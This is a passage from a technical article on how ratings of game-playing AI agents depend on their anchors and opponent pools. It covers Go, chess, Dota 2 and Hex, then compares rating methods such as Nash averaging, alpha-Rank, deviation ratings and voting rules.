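The world's top player was rated 3845 at the time. Depending on the anchor, the replica is therefore almost as good as the best human, around the top 100, or around the top 300.

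The results differ because the gaps between the anchors are not the same on the human and program scales. The European formula gives a player rated G_A this chance of beating one rated G_B:

1 / (1 + ((3300 − G_A)/(3300 − G_B))^7)

Pachi at 2200 should therefore beat GnuGo at 1050 with odds of about 150 to 1, or 870 Elo points. In the games between programs, the weaker Pachi was only 231 points above GnuGo. The 639-point difference carries over in full to the replica's rating and equals the gap between 3813 and 3174. More games between the replica and either program would not reduce this difference. The human ranks are also rough, because Pachi used a different amount of search on KGS than in the tournament.

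A fourth route links the replica to Lee Sedol through AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Lee, and gives the replica a rating 31 points above his. It assumes that AlphaGo Lee's 4–1 win over him with two hours per player predicts how well AlphaGo Lee would do with one second per move.

A similar chain for KataGo starts from an assumption instead of a measured rating. The program ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four professionals, ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world at the time. The estimate assumes that ELF would beat the top player at least 90% of the time and places it at 4245, 400 points above that player's 3845. It adds 150 points for a later version of ELF, then uses games between programs and differences in search to work down to a KataGo network without search, at about 2738, the level of a weak professional. But 20 straight wins only support a win rate above 83%, or a lead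 of 277 points, so the starting value and every rating derived from it could be more than 120 points too high.

On KGS, bots using a similar KataGo network without search ranked between 31st and 35th, close to several of Europe's strongest players. This is more direct evidence than the chain, but people concentrate less on an online server than in tournaments, and some may secretly use a program. Players can also face the same bot repeatedly until they find a weakness, while the bot does not adapt. AlphaGo Zero's network without search is rated more than 300 points above the KataGo estimate, although KataGo's network is probably at least as strong. The two ratings come from different chains, so the gap between them is weak evidence about the networks' relative strength.

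### Humans and bots on Lichess

Playing people directly removes the chain, but the rating still depends on which people or programs the agent plays. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a chess network to imitate the evaluations of the engine Stockfish 16. The network did not learn by self-play, but the researchers faced the same problem in rating it. They entered it in blitz games on Lichess, where it first played mostly bots. They then refused games with other bots so that it played only humans.

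The same network got a rating of 2299 from 228 games against bots and 2895 from 174 games against humans. The rating against humans is well within grandmaster level, while the rating against bots is below that of most grandmasters. The 596-point difference is too large to be explained by random error, which is usually a few dozen points over a few hundred games.

Ruoss and colleagues suggest three explanations. First, humans tend to resign lost positions while bots play on, and the network sometimes failed to finish off a winning game because it rated several moves as equally good. Second, humans on Lichess rarely play bots, so few games connect the two pools and their ratings may have drifted apart. Third, a chess master who looked at the games thought the network made occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more severely. The second explanation is a problem with the rating scale,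 while the other two are real differences in how well the network does against each kind of opponent. Ruoss and colleagues did not measure how much each contributes.

The researchers also held a tournament between the network and several engines, and set its scale by fixing their network at 2299.

| Program | Tournament | Lichess, against bots | Lichess, against humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network | 2299 | 2299 | 2895 |
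| AlphaZero with search | 2470 | – | – |
| Leela Chess Zero with search | 2858 | 2620 | – |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms for each legal move | 2711 | 2713 | – |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 | 2940 | – |

If the human rating were the anchor, every tournament rating would be 596 points higher, and AlphaZero with search would be at 3066 instead of 2470, but no result would change. Comparing a rating against humans with a rating against bots is more misleading, because it can put two players in the wrong order. The network was rated 2895 against humans, while Stockfish, at the setting the network learned from, was rated 2713 against bots. In the tournament, that version of Stockfish was 412 points stronger than the network.

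The bot ratings mostly match the tournament ratings, although each engine played only 30 to 46 games on Lichess. The exception is Leela Chess Zero with search, rated 238 points lower on Lichess. So an engine's ratings can differ by a couple of hundred points even between two pools made up mainly of programs.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of the same size to copy Stockfish's best moves. They rated it on Lichess in standard chess and in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting position. It got 1550 after 100 fast standard games and 1571 after 100 games of Chess960. They conclude from these ratings that it plays Chess960 almost as well as standard chess against players on the site.

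The results were different in Mészáros and colleagues' own tournament, where the network played five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six in standard chess and fifth of six in Chess960, where its relative rating was 198 points lower. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that humans lose more of their strength in Chess960 because they rely on memorised openings, while Stockfish searches for good moves in both games. This is plausible, but the network's Lichess opponents also differed between the two games. Humans played 14% of the standard games and 57% of the Chess960 games, and the opponents' average rating was 1572 in standard chess and 2041 in Chess960. If bots are harder opponents than humans with the same rating, as they seemed to be for Ruoss and colleagues' network, the larger share of humans could have raised the Chess960 rating. Mészáros and colleagues acknowledge that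 they could not control who played their network and that this may have biased the ratings.

### Peaks, first places and direct matches

A rating on a human ladder also moves with luck, so its peak is misleading. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) describes a competitive Pokémon agent that played on the human ladder of the website Pokémon Showdown. Its rating started at 1000 and peaked at 1492, and it entered the top 500 players but fell out of that group within ten matches. Over 75 matches it won 58.7% against opponents with an average rating of about 1320, which implies a rating near 1380. The paper reports the agent's strength as 1350 to 1400 rather than 1492.

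A scaled-up version won 59.6% against the first version in internal tests, a lead of about 67 rating points. On the ladder it won 60.0% of its matches, and *PokaiTrainer* found no noticeable advantage. The ladder runs were too short to show that the internal lead was inflated. The scaled-up version's win rate in individual games was 2.9 percentage points higher than the first version's, with a standard error of about 5, which does not rule out a real improvement of the expected size.

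An agent can also rank first on a human ladder without beating the ladder's best player. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* awards an agent a gold medal if its fitted rating is higher than every rating on a frozen human ladder. An agent can earn one by beating weaker opponents more reliably than the leader did, while still losing to the leader. The paper states that a medal does not establish a head-to-head win. It also states that its records do not independently validate the original human ratings, so any error in those ratings remains in the agent's rating.

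Direct games against the best humans avoid this problem. The Generals.io agent played the two people who shared the highest human rating on its ladder. According to *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, the agent beat one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18. These scores correspond to leads of 180 and 100 Elo points. The agent's Elo lead on the whole ladder is between them, so the human scale and the direct matches agree here.

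## How fixed engines are used as anchors

Game engines are more convenient anchors than people because an engine can play thousands of games, and a fixed version with fixed settings doesn't improve or tire. DeepMind used engines as anchors for AlphaZero, which extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues held a separate tournament for each game. The players were checkpoints from AlphaZero's training and one baseline program, which was Stockfish 8 in chess, Elmo in shogi and AlphaGo Lee in Go. Each player had one second per move. The researchers fitted the ratings with Coulom's program and set the baseline's rating to a publicly available value.

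That value determines only the height of the curve. If Stockfish's public rating were 100 points higher, every point on the chess curve would move up by 100, and AlphaZero would still overtake Stockfish at the same moment. The curves show AlphaZero overtaking the reference program after four hours of training in chess, less than two hours in shogi and eight hours in Go.

AlphaZero's lead over the baseline is estimated from more than their games against each other. The final checkpoint also played earlier checkpoints, which had themselves played the baseline, and the rating fit combines all these results. If games between checkpoints exaggerate the gaps between them, the fit overstates both the gains during training and the final lead. Each pool has only one outside program, which does little to correct this. AlphaZero does avoid the bias from lucky promotions, because it updates a single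 network continuously and has no promotion matches.

AlphaGo Lee's rating of 3,739 comes from the chain of ratings that starts with Fan Hui, so errors in that chain carry over to AlphaZero's Go curve. The AlphaZero paper cites only the AlphaGo Zero paper for the public ratings of AlphaGo Lee, Stockfish and Elmo. Since the AlphaGo Zero paper is about Go, a reader cannot tell which lists supplied the ratings of Stockfish and Elmo.

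### The curves and the matches

Silver and colleagues also had the fully trained AlphaZero play a 100-game match in each game, at one minute per move. These matches need no anchor. The last two columns give the rating lead implied by each score and the standard error of that lead.

| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses | Implied lead | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 | 100 | 17 |
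| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | 402 | 59 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | 60 | – | 40 | 70 | 35 |

AlphaZero lost eight shogi games to Elmo and no chess games to Stockfish, yet its Elo lead over Elmo is four times its lead over Stockfish. This is because most of the chess games were draws, and each draw pulls the score towards 50%. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress the Elo scale in top-level chess. A 100-point lead in chess is therefore a different achievement from a 100-point lead in shogi, even if both scales have a sound anchor.

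The matches and the curves measure different gaps. In another test, Silver and colleagues varied the thinking time from 40 milliseconds per move upwards, and AlphaZero gained more from extra time than Stockfish or Elmo did. Its lead in the matches, played at one minute per move, should therefore be larger than its lead on the curves, which used one second. In Go the opponents also differ, because AlphaGo Lee anchors the curve but the match was against AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind had earlier plotted that version of AlphaGo Zero at about 4,500, so the match would put AlphaZero near 4,570, again on the scale that starts with Fan Hui.

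The match is better evidence than the curve on whether AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish. The curve is more useful for seeing how quickly AlphaZero improved, provided the anchor is close enough in strength to the checkpoints.

### When an agent outgrows its anchor

A one-sided match says little about the size of the gap. If a player's expected score is p and there are no draws, the information that one game gives about the rating gap is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when the players are equal. After n games, the standard error of the gap is roughly

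174 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

| True gap | Expected score | Information per game, compared with an even match | Games needed for a standard error of 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 302 |
| 200 | 76% | 73% | 413 |
| 400 | 91% | 33% | 913 |
| 800 | 99% | 4% | 7,700 |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 0.4% | 75,600 |

An agent that improves from 800 to 1,000 points above its anchor raises its expected score from 99.0% to 99.7%, which is less than one extra win in a 100-game match. Its curve therefore looks flat even though the agent has improved a lot.

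*Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* has examples at both ends of this range. The paper introduces KLENT, a method for learning board games without look-ahead search during training, and tests it against fixed baseline networks from Pgx, a library of game simulators. With search added for the test, KLENT scored 89% against the baseline in 9×9 Go and 98% in Hex, each with a standard error of one percentage point. The Go score implies a lead of 363 points, which would change by less than 20 if the score were one percentage point higher or lower. The Hex score implies a lead of 676 points, but 97% would imply 604 and 99% would imply 798.

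The same arithmetic helps to distinguish a real plateau from an anchor that is too weak to show further improvement. In 9×9 Go, one version of AlphaZero scored 57% against the baseline after 800 million simulated moves, 80% after 1.6 billion, and 89% after both 4 billion and 4.8 billion. Another 100 rating points would have raised that score to about 93.5%, so this plateau is probably real. In Hex, another 100 points would raise a score of 98% only to 98.9%, which would be harder to detect.

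Replacing the old anchor with a stronger one solves the problem only if the two scales are connected. KLENT won all 100 of its games against GnuGo and 81% of its games against the stronger program Pachi. The Pachi result implies a lead of about 250 rating points, but the GnuGo result gives only a lower limit on the lead. To put both leads on one scale, a researcher needs the rating gap between Pachi and GnuGo, which has to come from other games.

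### What an engine's rating refers to

An anchor is defined by the engine and the conditions it runs under. Silver and colleagues ran Stockfish on 64 processor threads with one gigabyte of memory for storing positions. The same version on a single thread, or with more time per move, is a different player. If a public list tested Stockfish under other conditions, that rating doesn't apply to Stockfish as it ran in AlphaZero's tournament. How an engine divides its time can also matter, as it did for Stockfish in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament.

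Engine lists such as CCRL are also pools. Their compilers play engines against each other on chosen hardware at a chosen speed, and the results determine only the differences between ratings. A rating of 3300 on one list therefore need not equal 3300 on another list or on FIDE's scale for humans. Changing the engines on a list can also change the rating differences, as in any other pool.

Stockfish's skill levels are a popular alternative because they supply opponents of many strengths. *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 levels, from 0 to 20. At lower levels, Stockfish still searches deeply but deliberately chooses worse moves more often. The official rating estimates, which come from tournaments between the levels, are about 1,320 for level 0, 1,468 for level 1, 2,204 for level 5 and at least 3,200 for level 20. The paper recommends treating these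 estimates as approximate because they depend on the version, hardware, time limit and memory.

Frisoni and colleagues used Stockfish levels 0 to 5 to rate a language model that imitates grandmasters. The model played 100 games against each level, and they calculated its rating with Glicko-2, using each level's official rating. They limited Stockfish to 100,000 positions per move instead of a fixed time, so that a faster computer would not make it stronger. This makes the test easier to repeat, but the official ratings came from other settings, so each level may have been stronger or weaker than its rating.

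The same engine level can have different ratings in different studies. Frisoni and colleagues describe a project that calibrated levels 1, 3 and 5 on the Lichess rating scale before using them as opponents. The project calibrated them with Maia, a family of bots trained on games by human players in particular rating ranges. An agent that scores 50% against level 3 would get that level's Lichess rating in this project, but could get the level's official rating in another.

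Frisoni and colleagues reviewed 13 papers on chess language models, only five of which estimated a playing strength. No two of the five used the same combination of rating system, opponents and number of games. Frisoni and colleagues conclude that the ratings cannot fairly be compared between papers.

### Leela's results against weaker engines

An agent can get several different ratings from the same rating list, even a carefully measured one. In September 2018, Laskos tested one version of Leela Chess Zero against four groups of conventional engines and reported the results in a computer chess forum thread, *Leela doesn't obey well the Elo curve set by regular engines*. The conventional engines' ratings came from FGRL, a public list with very many games per engine. Leela played 72 games against each group.

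| Opponents | Average FGRL rating | Leela's score | Leela's implied rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three leading engines | 3380 | 41.7% | 3322 |
| Versions of them from about five years earlier | 3069 | 59.7% | 3137 |
| Three weaker engines | 2855 | 70.8% | 3009 |
| Three much weaker engines | 2274 | 92.4% | 2707 |

The implied rating falls by 615 points from the first group to the last. Random error is too small to explain this drop, because the 95% margins are about 46 points for the first group and 138 for the last. A player rated 3322 should score 81% against the second group and 94% against the third, far more than Leela did.

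Participants in the thread blamed tactical blunders and a failure to finish off won games. One of them, Branko Radovanovic, compared Leela to an engine that crashes in 20% of its games. Such an engine can't score above 80%, even against the weakest opponent. If it would be rated 3000 without the crashes, its results would imply a rating of 2930 against an opponent rated 3000, 2770 against one rated 2600 and 2238 against one rated 2000. Frisoni and colleagues' language model had a similar weakness, because it forfeited a game when it produced an illegal move. When they restricted it to legal moves, its score against Stockfish's level 0 rose from 69.7% to 78.1%, a gain of 76 rating points.

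Laskos found that the first three results agreed if he replaced the 400 in the Elo formula with 1,000. This flattens the curve, so a given rating gap predicts a less one-sided score. Leela's implied ratings against the first three groups are then 3234, 3240 and 3240. (The post gives them as about 100 points higher, apparently because of an addition error.) Laskos predicted the fourth group's result before testing it, and the actual result was within the margin of error, although that margin was wide. He suggested that if AlphaZero behaved the same way, its 100-point lead over Stockfish would correspond to 250 points between conventional engines. Nobody in the thread could test this because AlphaZero was not publicly available.

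Based on games between conventional engines, the FGRL list puts the leading engines 311 points above the versions from five years earlier, but Leela's scores against the two groups imply a gap of only 127 points. Leela may play unusually badly against weaker engines, or newer engines may be unusually good at beating older engines of the same kind. Laskos also used four processor cores and a slightly slower time limit than the list, which may have changed the gaps somewhat. Whatever the cause, anchoring Leela to one group instead of the other would change its rating by 184 points.

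### A ladder of reference agents

Using a series of anchors at different strengths avoids the problem of outgrowing a single one. OpenAI did this for OpenAI Five, its program for the five-a-side video game Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a pool of 83 reference agents, mostly saved versions of OpenAI Five. The researchers ran many games between these agents to calculate their TrueSkill ratings, with random play set to zero. A hand-written program that could beat beginners was rated about 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions was rated 254.

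During a training run, a separate group of computers repeatedly downloaded the latest version of the agent and played it against the reference agents. After each game, the system updated that version's rating but left the reference agent's unchanged. It recorded a rating after 750 games, about every two hours, and moved on to the next version, using the previous version's rating as the starting estimate.

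The system tried to choose only opponents within 10 TrueSkill points of the agent. By the paper's estimate, the stronger side wins about 85% of games at a 10-point gap. That win rate corresponds to a gap of about 300 Elo points, and such a game still gives about half as much information as one between equals. The researchers added stronger reference agents whenever the current agent became too strong for the old ones, then used one fixed set of 83 for all the results in the paper.

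Because the reference ratings are constant, new agents do not affect each other's ratings, and researchers can compare two training runs that use the same ladder. However, the ladder's steps may not be the right size. The top agent is more than 25 steps of 10 points above random play, and the ratings between them are based on games between agents of similar strength. Most of these agents also come from the same project, so any tendency to do especially well against related agents could make the rating gaps too large.

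Dota 2 also changed during the project, because its publisher regularly updates it and OpenAI added characters and actions. Agents trained on different versions have to play each other on one version, which favours the agent trained on it. OpenAI adapted the older agents' code to run on the newest version, but those agents had not learned to play it. OpenAI acknowledges that this inflated the ratings of newer agents. A reference agent can therefore become weaker even though its network stays the same.

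### Mixed pools of rival programs

KataGo's developer, David Wu, used a pool that included programs from other projects. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Leela Zero's networks were the main series of opponents. Networks fewer than 35 versions apart played each other about 45 times. KataGo's networks and ELF's final network then played opponents drawn from the pool.

The program that arranged these games kept estimating each player's rating from all the results so far, and chose each pairing with a frequency proportional to the information it would give, p(1 − p). A pairing with a 400-point gap therefore came up a third as often as an even one, and a pairing with an 800-point gap about 4% as often. This uses computing time efficiently, but it makes the schedule depend on the ratings, which matters if the results are non-additive.

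A mixed pool still guards against inflated ratings better than a pool of KataGo networks alone. A KataGo network that had only learned to beat other KataGo networks would do worse than expected against Leela Zero and ELF, which would lower its rating. But the mixed pool only exposes weaknesses that Leela Zero and ELF can exploit. All three projects trained networks by self-play with the same kind of search, so their networks may share some weaknesses.

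Wu also ran three direct matches of 400 games against ELF under different conditions:

| Conditions | KataGo's wins | Implied lead | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 search steps per move for each side | 239 | 69 | 36 |
| 9 seconds per move | 246 | 81 | 36 |
| 7.5 seconds per move, with ELF's search set to run faster | 254 | 96 | 37 |

KataGo led under all three conditions, so its advantage was not limited to one of them. The differences between the three leads are within the margins of error, so they do not show that the conditions mattered. As with AlphaZero and Stockfish, the direct matches support the claim about which program was stronger without relying on the rest of the pool.

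Wu made another pool to measure how much each of KataGo's training techniques helped. It contained networks from KataGo's main run and from shorter runs that each left out one technique, and its ratings came from about 147,000 games. With equal training compute, the main run reached 1329 and a run without one of the changes to the network's design reached 1153. Wu warns that these ratings are not directly comparable with those from the pool that included Leela Zero and ELF, although networks from KataGo's main run played in both.

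### Perfect play as zero

In a few games, researchers can use a perfect player as the anchor, as Jones did with MoHex in the study of Hex. Perfect play depends only on the rules, so hardware and software versions do not affect it as long as the program plays perfectly. No agent can surpass a perfect player, so as agents improve, they get closer to the anchor's strength and their games against it become more informative.

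The best agents in Jones's study played 128 games against MoHex and scored about 50%. In Hex without a rule to balance the start, the first player can always win with perfect play. Jones therefore had the agents play matches in pairs, once with each colour, so that two perfect players would split the points.

A single agent's score over 128 games fixes the zero point to within about 60 rating points. That error shifts all the ratings on a given board size equally, so it does not affect the gaps between agents. Those gaps come from the games between agents, and knowing the position of perfect play more precisely would not correct an error in them.

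Having the weaker agents play MoHex too might not settle the matter, because perfect players can choose different moves. In a position that is lost against best play, every move loses in theory, so a perfect player can choose any of them. One perfect program might set traps for a weak opponent there, while another might choose at random. The two would tie over a pair of games against each other but could score differently against the same weak agent.

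The method is also limited to games that a program can play perfectly. MoHex does so on boards up to 9×9, so Jones stopped at that size. The distance between random and perfect play grew by about 500 points with each increase in board size. No program is known to play perfect chess, or perfect Go on a full-sized board, so researchers have to choose an imperfect anchor for those games.

### Why one fixed rating does not hold the others in place

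An anchor only removes the free constant from a set of ratings. New players or a new schedule can still change the gaps between ratings, and when they do, a baseline anchored at 1000 stays fixed while the other ratings move. In the earlier 75% example with B anchored at 1000, A's rating falls from 1191 to 1131 when C joins an equal round robin.

The KLENT paper's Othello results show the same effect with real programs, although it is small. The round robin included a player that moves at random, a network from another AlphaZero project, the Pgx baseline and the paper's own AlphaZero agent. The agent scored 58% against the baseline, which gives it a rating of 1056 if the baseline is fixed at 1000. Fitting all six pairings together lowers the rating to about 1046, partly because the agent scored 97% against the random player while the baseline scored 100%. The 10-point change is much smaller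 than the random error in a 100-game match, but it comes entirely from adding the other two players to the fit.

After seeing significant shifts of this kind in preliminary experiments, the paper's authors provide Elo ratings only as a supplement to win rates. To calculate these ratings, they fix the baseline at 1000 and use only each agent's win rate W against it:

R = 1000 + 400 × log10(W / (1 − W))

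No other agent appears in this formula, so adding agents to the comparison cannot change R. However, the rating contains no more information than the win rate. It describes how an agent does against one opponent, and predicts its results against others only if the Elo model holds.

The KLENT paper also does not compare its Elo ratings with those in other papers, because a fair comparison would need identical tournaments, and the full details of the tournaments behind the Pgx and Gumbel AlphaZero ratings are not public. Gumbel AlphaZero is a variant of AlphaZero that needs less search, and was the strongest of the methods compared with KLENT. Even if every paper gave the same baseline the same rating, the ratings would be comparable only if the papers also used the same other opponents, settings and match schedule, or rated every agent only by its games against the baseline.

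OpenAI's ladder avoids part of this problem by fixing all 83 reference ratings instead of one, but a new agent's rating still depends on which reference agents are chosen and how often it plays each of them. If Laskos had fixed the ratings of all twelve engines in his tests, Leela's rating would still have depended on which of them it played.

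## Rating methods designed to resist changes in the pool

An alternative to fixing reference ratings is to keep every agent in the pool and calculate how much weight each should have as an opponent. Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in the same paper as multidimensional Elo, chooses the weights so that exact copies of an agent share the weight a single copy would have.

### How Nash averaging works

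The method starts with the win rate for every pair of agents and converts it to log-odds:

a_ij = log(p_ij / p_ji)

These numbers are the payoffs in a meta-game in which two meta-players each choose an agent without seeing the other's choice. If the first chooses i and the second chooses j, the first receives a_ij and the second loses the same amount. A meta-player can also choose at random, picking each agent j with probability p_j.

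In a Nash equilibrium, neither meta-player can do better by changing their own choice alone. This game always has an equilibrium in which both meta-players use the same mixture of agents, and that mixture satisfies

sum over j of p_j × a_ij ≤ 0, for every agent i

This means no agent has an advantage over the mixture when its log-odds are averaged with the weights p_j. The sum on the left is agent i's score. Some pools have many equilibria, so Balduzzi and colleagues use the one with the greatest entropy, which spreads the weight as evenly as possible. They prove that every pool has exactly one such maximum-entropy equilibrium.

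The mixture breaks even against itself, so the agents' scores, weighted by their probabilities, add up to zero. Since every score is zero or less, any agent with a nonzero probability must score zero.

In the earlier cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A 99% of the time, the log-odds are 4.6 in each pairing. In a cycle of three, each agent's weight is proportional to the log-odds between the other two, so here each agent gets 1/3. If a researcher adds a copy of C, the weights become 1/3 for A, 1/3 for B and 1/6 for each C. A's score is then

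1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 4.6 − 1/6 × 4.6 − 1/6 × 4.6 = 0

B and both copies of C also score zero, as they did before. Giving every agent equal weight would instead put B 400 Elo points above A.

Nash averaging also removes most of the effect of the match schedule. It uses one win rate per pair, so extra games between two agents make that win rate more precise without giving it more weight. But it requires results for every pair, and a prior or similar adjustment when one agent wins every game against another, because the log-odds are then infinite.

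### When one agent beats all the others

If one agent beats every other, Nash averaging gives it all the weight, and each agent's score is its log-odds of beating that agent. In the earlier example where A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 75% of the time, A scores 0 and B scores −191 in Elo points. This 191-point lead stays the same however many weaker agents join, whereas under Elo it fell to 131 when C joined the pool.

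B and C both score −191, even though B beats C in three games out of four. Their games against each other don't affect the scores because the method gives neither agent any weight.

This makes it awkward to measure progress in self-play. If each new checkpoint beats all the earlier ones, the latest always scores zero, so its score does not rise during training. Rescoring every checkpoint at the end of the run would produce a curve, but every point would then depend on games against the final checkpoint. Early checkpoints would lose nearly all of those games, and such one-sided results give imprecise estimates of the gap in strength.

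### Sudden jumps

A small change in the results can change the weights completely. Balduzzi and colleagues show this with an example that gradually turns a cycle into a clear order. The log-odds are 1 + ε for A against B and for B against C, and 2ε − 1 for A against C. The table gives the scores in Elo points.

| ε | A's win rate against B, and B's against C | A's win rate against C | Weights of A, B and C | Scores of A, B and C |
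|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 45% | 47%, 7%, 47% | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.5 | 82% | 50% | 50%, 0%, 50% | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.51 | 82% | 50.5% | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0, −262, −3 |
| 0.6 | 83% | 55% | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0, −278, −35 |

As ε passes ½, A starts to beat C and gets all the weight, and B's score falls by 262 points. The same change would alter the gaps between Elo ratings by only a few points. With 100 games between A and C, A's measured win rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so chance could easily determine whether B is rated level with the others or far behind.

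Balduzzi and colleagues prove that if the log-odds change slightly, the old mixture is still almost unbeatable, even though the new equilibrium may be very different. This weaker kind of stability helps in choosing a strong team of agents, but it does not keep the scores stable.

At exactly ½, even adding an exact copy can change a score. The pool then has many equilibria, and adding a copy of A changes which of them is the most even. The weights become 1/3 each for A, its copy and C, and B's score drops from 0 to −87. Balduzzi and colleagues' theorem that copies make no difference therefore needs an exception for such ties, although exact ties should be uncommon in measured win rates.

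### Near-copies

The guarantee covers exact copies, but checkpoints from a training run are usually near-copies. Even two identical agents will have slightly different results after a finite number of games.

A large change in the weights sometimes has little effect on the scores. In the 99% cycle, suppose the second C has the same results as the first against A and B, but beats the first C 51% of the time. The better C then gets the whole 1/3 weight and the weaker C gets none, but the weaker C's score falls by only about 2 points and the other scores stay at zero.

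Near-copies can have a much larger effect when the pool is close to a tie. If A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time and C beats A 51% of the time, all three score zero. Adding an exact copy of A would change nothing. But if the new agent differs from an exact copy only by scoring 51% against C instead of 49%, no agent beats it. It and A then share all the weight, and B's score falls to −263, far below A and C.

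### A new best agent

Nash averaging gives no protection against a new agent that beats the current best, which is what self-play training is meant to produce. Consider a pool where A beats B 75% of the time and C 90% of the time. A has all the weight. A new agent, D, then beats all three:

| Agent | Score before D joins | D's win rate against it | Score after D joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60% | −70 |
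| B | −191 | 55% | −35 |
| C | −382 | 80% | −241 |
| D | – | – | 0 |

All three scores change, and B is now 35 points above A, although A still beats B three times out of four. If the results fitted the Elo model, D would have lowered every score by 70 points without changing the gaps between them. As with Elo, the gaps change because the results are non-additive.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* found that Nash averaging was similarly sensitive on real data, the results of eight agents on 54 Atari games. In this version of the method, one meta-player chooses an agent and the other chooses a game, trying to keep the agent's score low. Only four of the 54 games received any weight, and four agents tied for first place. Adding a human player and a player that moved at random shifted the weight to a set of four games that included only one of the original four, and the human replaced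 one of the agents in the tie.

Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that Nash averaging depends on the agents in the pool, that researchers can't choose how much weight each opponent gets, and that the method emphasizes the most difficult opponents. They expect it to work best with a diverse set of agents, and a pool of checkpoints from one training run is not very diverse.

### Alpha-Rank

Nash averaging applies only to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Alpha-Rank, introduced in 2019, covers games with any number of players, including those in which players share some interests. *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (Marris, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) describes it as based on an evolutionary process. The process keeps switching from one agent to another that does better against it, and an agent's rating is the long-run share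 of time the process spends on it.

Adding copies of an agent can change these ratings, as a simplified version of the method shows. At each step, the process picks another agent at random and switches to it if it usually beats the current one. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, the process spends a third of its time on each. With two copies of C in the pool, it spends 40% of its time on B and 20% on each of the other three agents. Two agents now beat A and only one beats each of the others, so the process is twice as likely to leave A at each step as to leave any other agent. B's rating rises and A's falls, as happens with Elo.

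### Deviation ratings

Marris and colleagues designed deviation ratings to cover the same range of games as alpha-Rank while being clone invariant. Their method uses a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which each player receives a recommended choice from a shared random device, and no player can expect to gain by ignoring the recommendation and committing to a fixed choice in advance.

An agent's deviation rating is the expected change in payoff for a player who always uses that agent instead of following the recommendations. At equilibrium, this change is zero or negative. A game can have many equilibria, so the algorithm first finds one that makes the largest rating as low as possible. It fixes the rating of any agent at that limit, then repeats the process for the remaining agents until all are rated. Each step is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve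 efficiently. Adding a copy of an agent only repeats a constraint already in the program, so it does not change the result.

The ratings also have a property that Marris and colleagues call mixture invariance. If a new agent plays each game as a randomly chosen existing agent, adding it leaves the existing ratings unchanged. Its own rating is the average of the ratings of the agents it copies, weighted by how often it copies each one.

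Marris and colleagues tested this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose if they choose the same move. They filled the pool with players who mixed the three moves in different proportions. Ordinary averages favoured rock when the mixtures were spread evenly, and scissors when most of the players preferred paper. Deviation ratings were equal in both pools, so the method can correct for having too many players of one kind. But it can't correct for a kind that is missing. In a pool where every player seldom chose scissors, the cycle disappeared and paper had the advantage.

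For two-player games with directly opposed interests, such as chess and Go, deviation ratings equal Nash averages up to a constant. They can therefore jump as described above, and adding a new best agent can change them too. Their main advantage is in games with more players or partly shared interests.

### Ratings based on voting

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* treats evaluation as an election. The agents are the candidates, and each task is a voter that ranks them. When agents play each other, each match is a vote that puts the winner above the loser. A voting rule combines the votes into one ranking. The method works for games with any number of players, and for tasks whose scores use different units, because it uses only the order of the agents.

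The paper lists Ranked Pairs, Schulze and maximal lotteries as clone invariant, but not Borda, Copeland or Kemeny-Young. Ranked Pairs takes the pairwise wins from largest to smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. Maximal lotteries, which voting theorists proposed in the 1960s, solve the same kind of meta-game as Nash averaging, but the payoff is the difference in votes between two agents instead of the log-odds.

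All three rules also rank an agent first if it beats every other agent head to head. They would rank A first in the earlier example, where A scores 55% against both B and C but Elo ranks B first because B scores 95% against C.

Turning matches into votes does not remove the effect of the schedule, though. If A and B play ten times as many games as the other pairs, their games produce ten times as many votes, which can change the outcome when the agents beat each other in a cycle. Researchers can avoid this by using win rates instead of counts.

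Treating tasks as voters also fits the paper's objection, mentioned earlier, to ignoring repeated tasks. A copied agent is an extra candidate and should not change the ranking of the others, but a copied task is an extra voter whose vote should count. In the paper's example, Nash averaging, which chooses the task weights itself, was applied to AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models. It placed about 87% of the weight on online shopping, the only task on which GPT-4 did not come first. GPT-4 therefore tied with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, although every voting rule in the paper ranked GPT-4 first.

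Clone invariance does not guarantee accurate predictions either. The paper tested several voting rules on about 31,000 human games of Diplomacy, a seven-player game of negotiation. Copeland and a form of approval voting predicted the order of finish in new games better than Elo, but neither rule is clone invariant.

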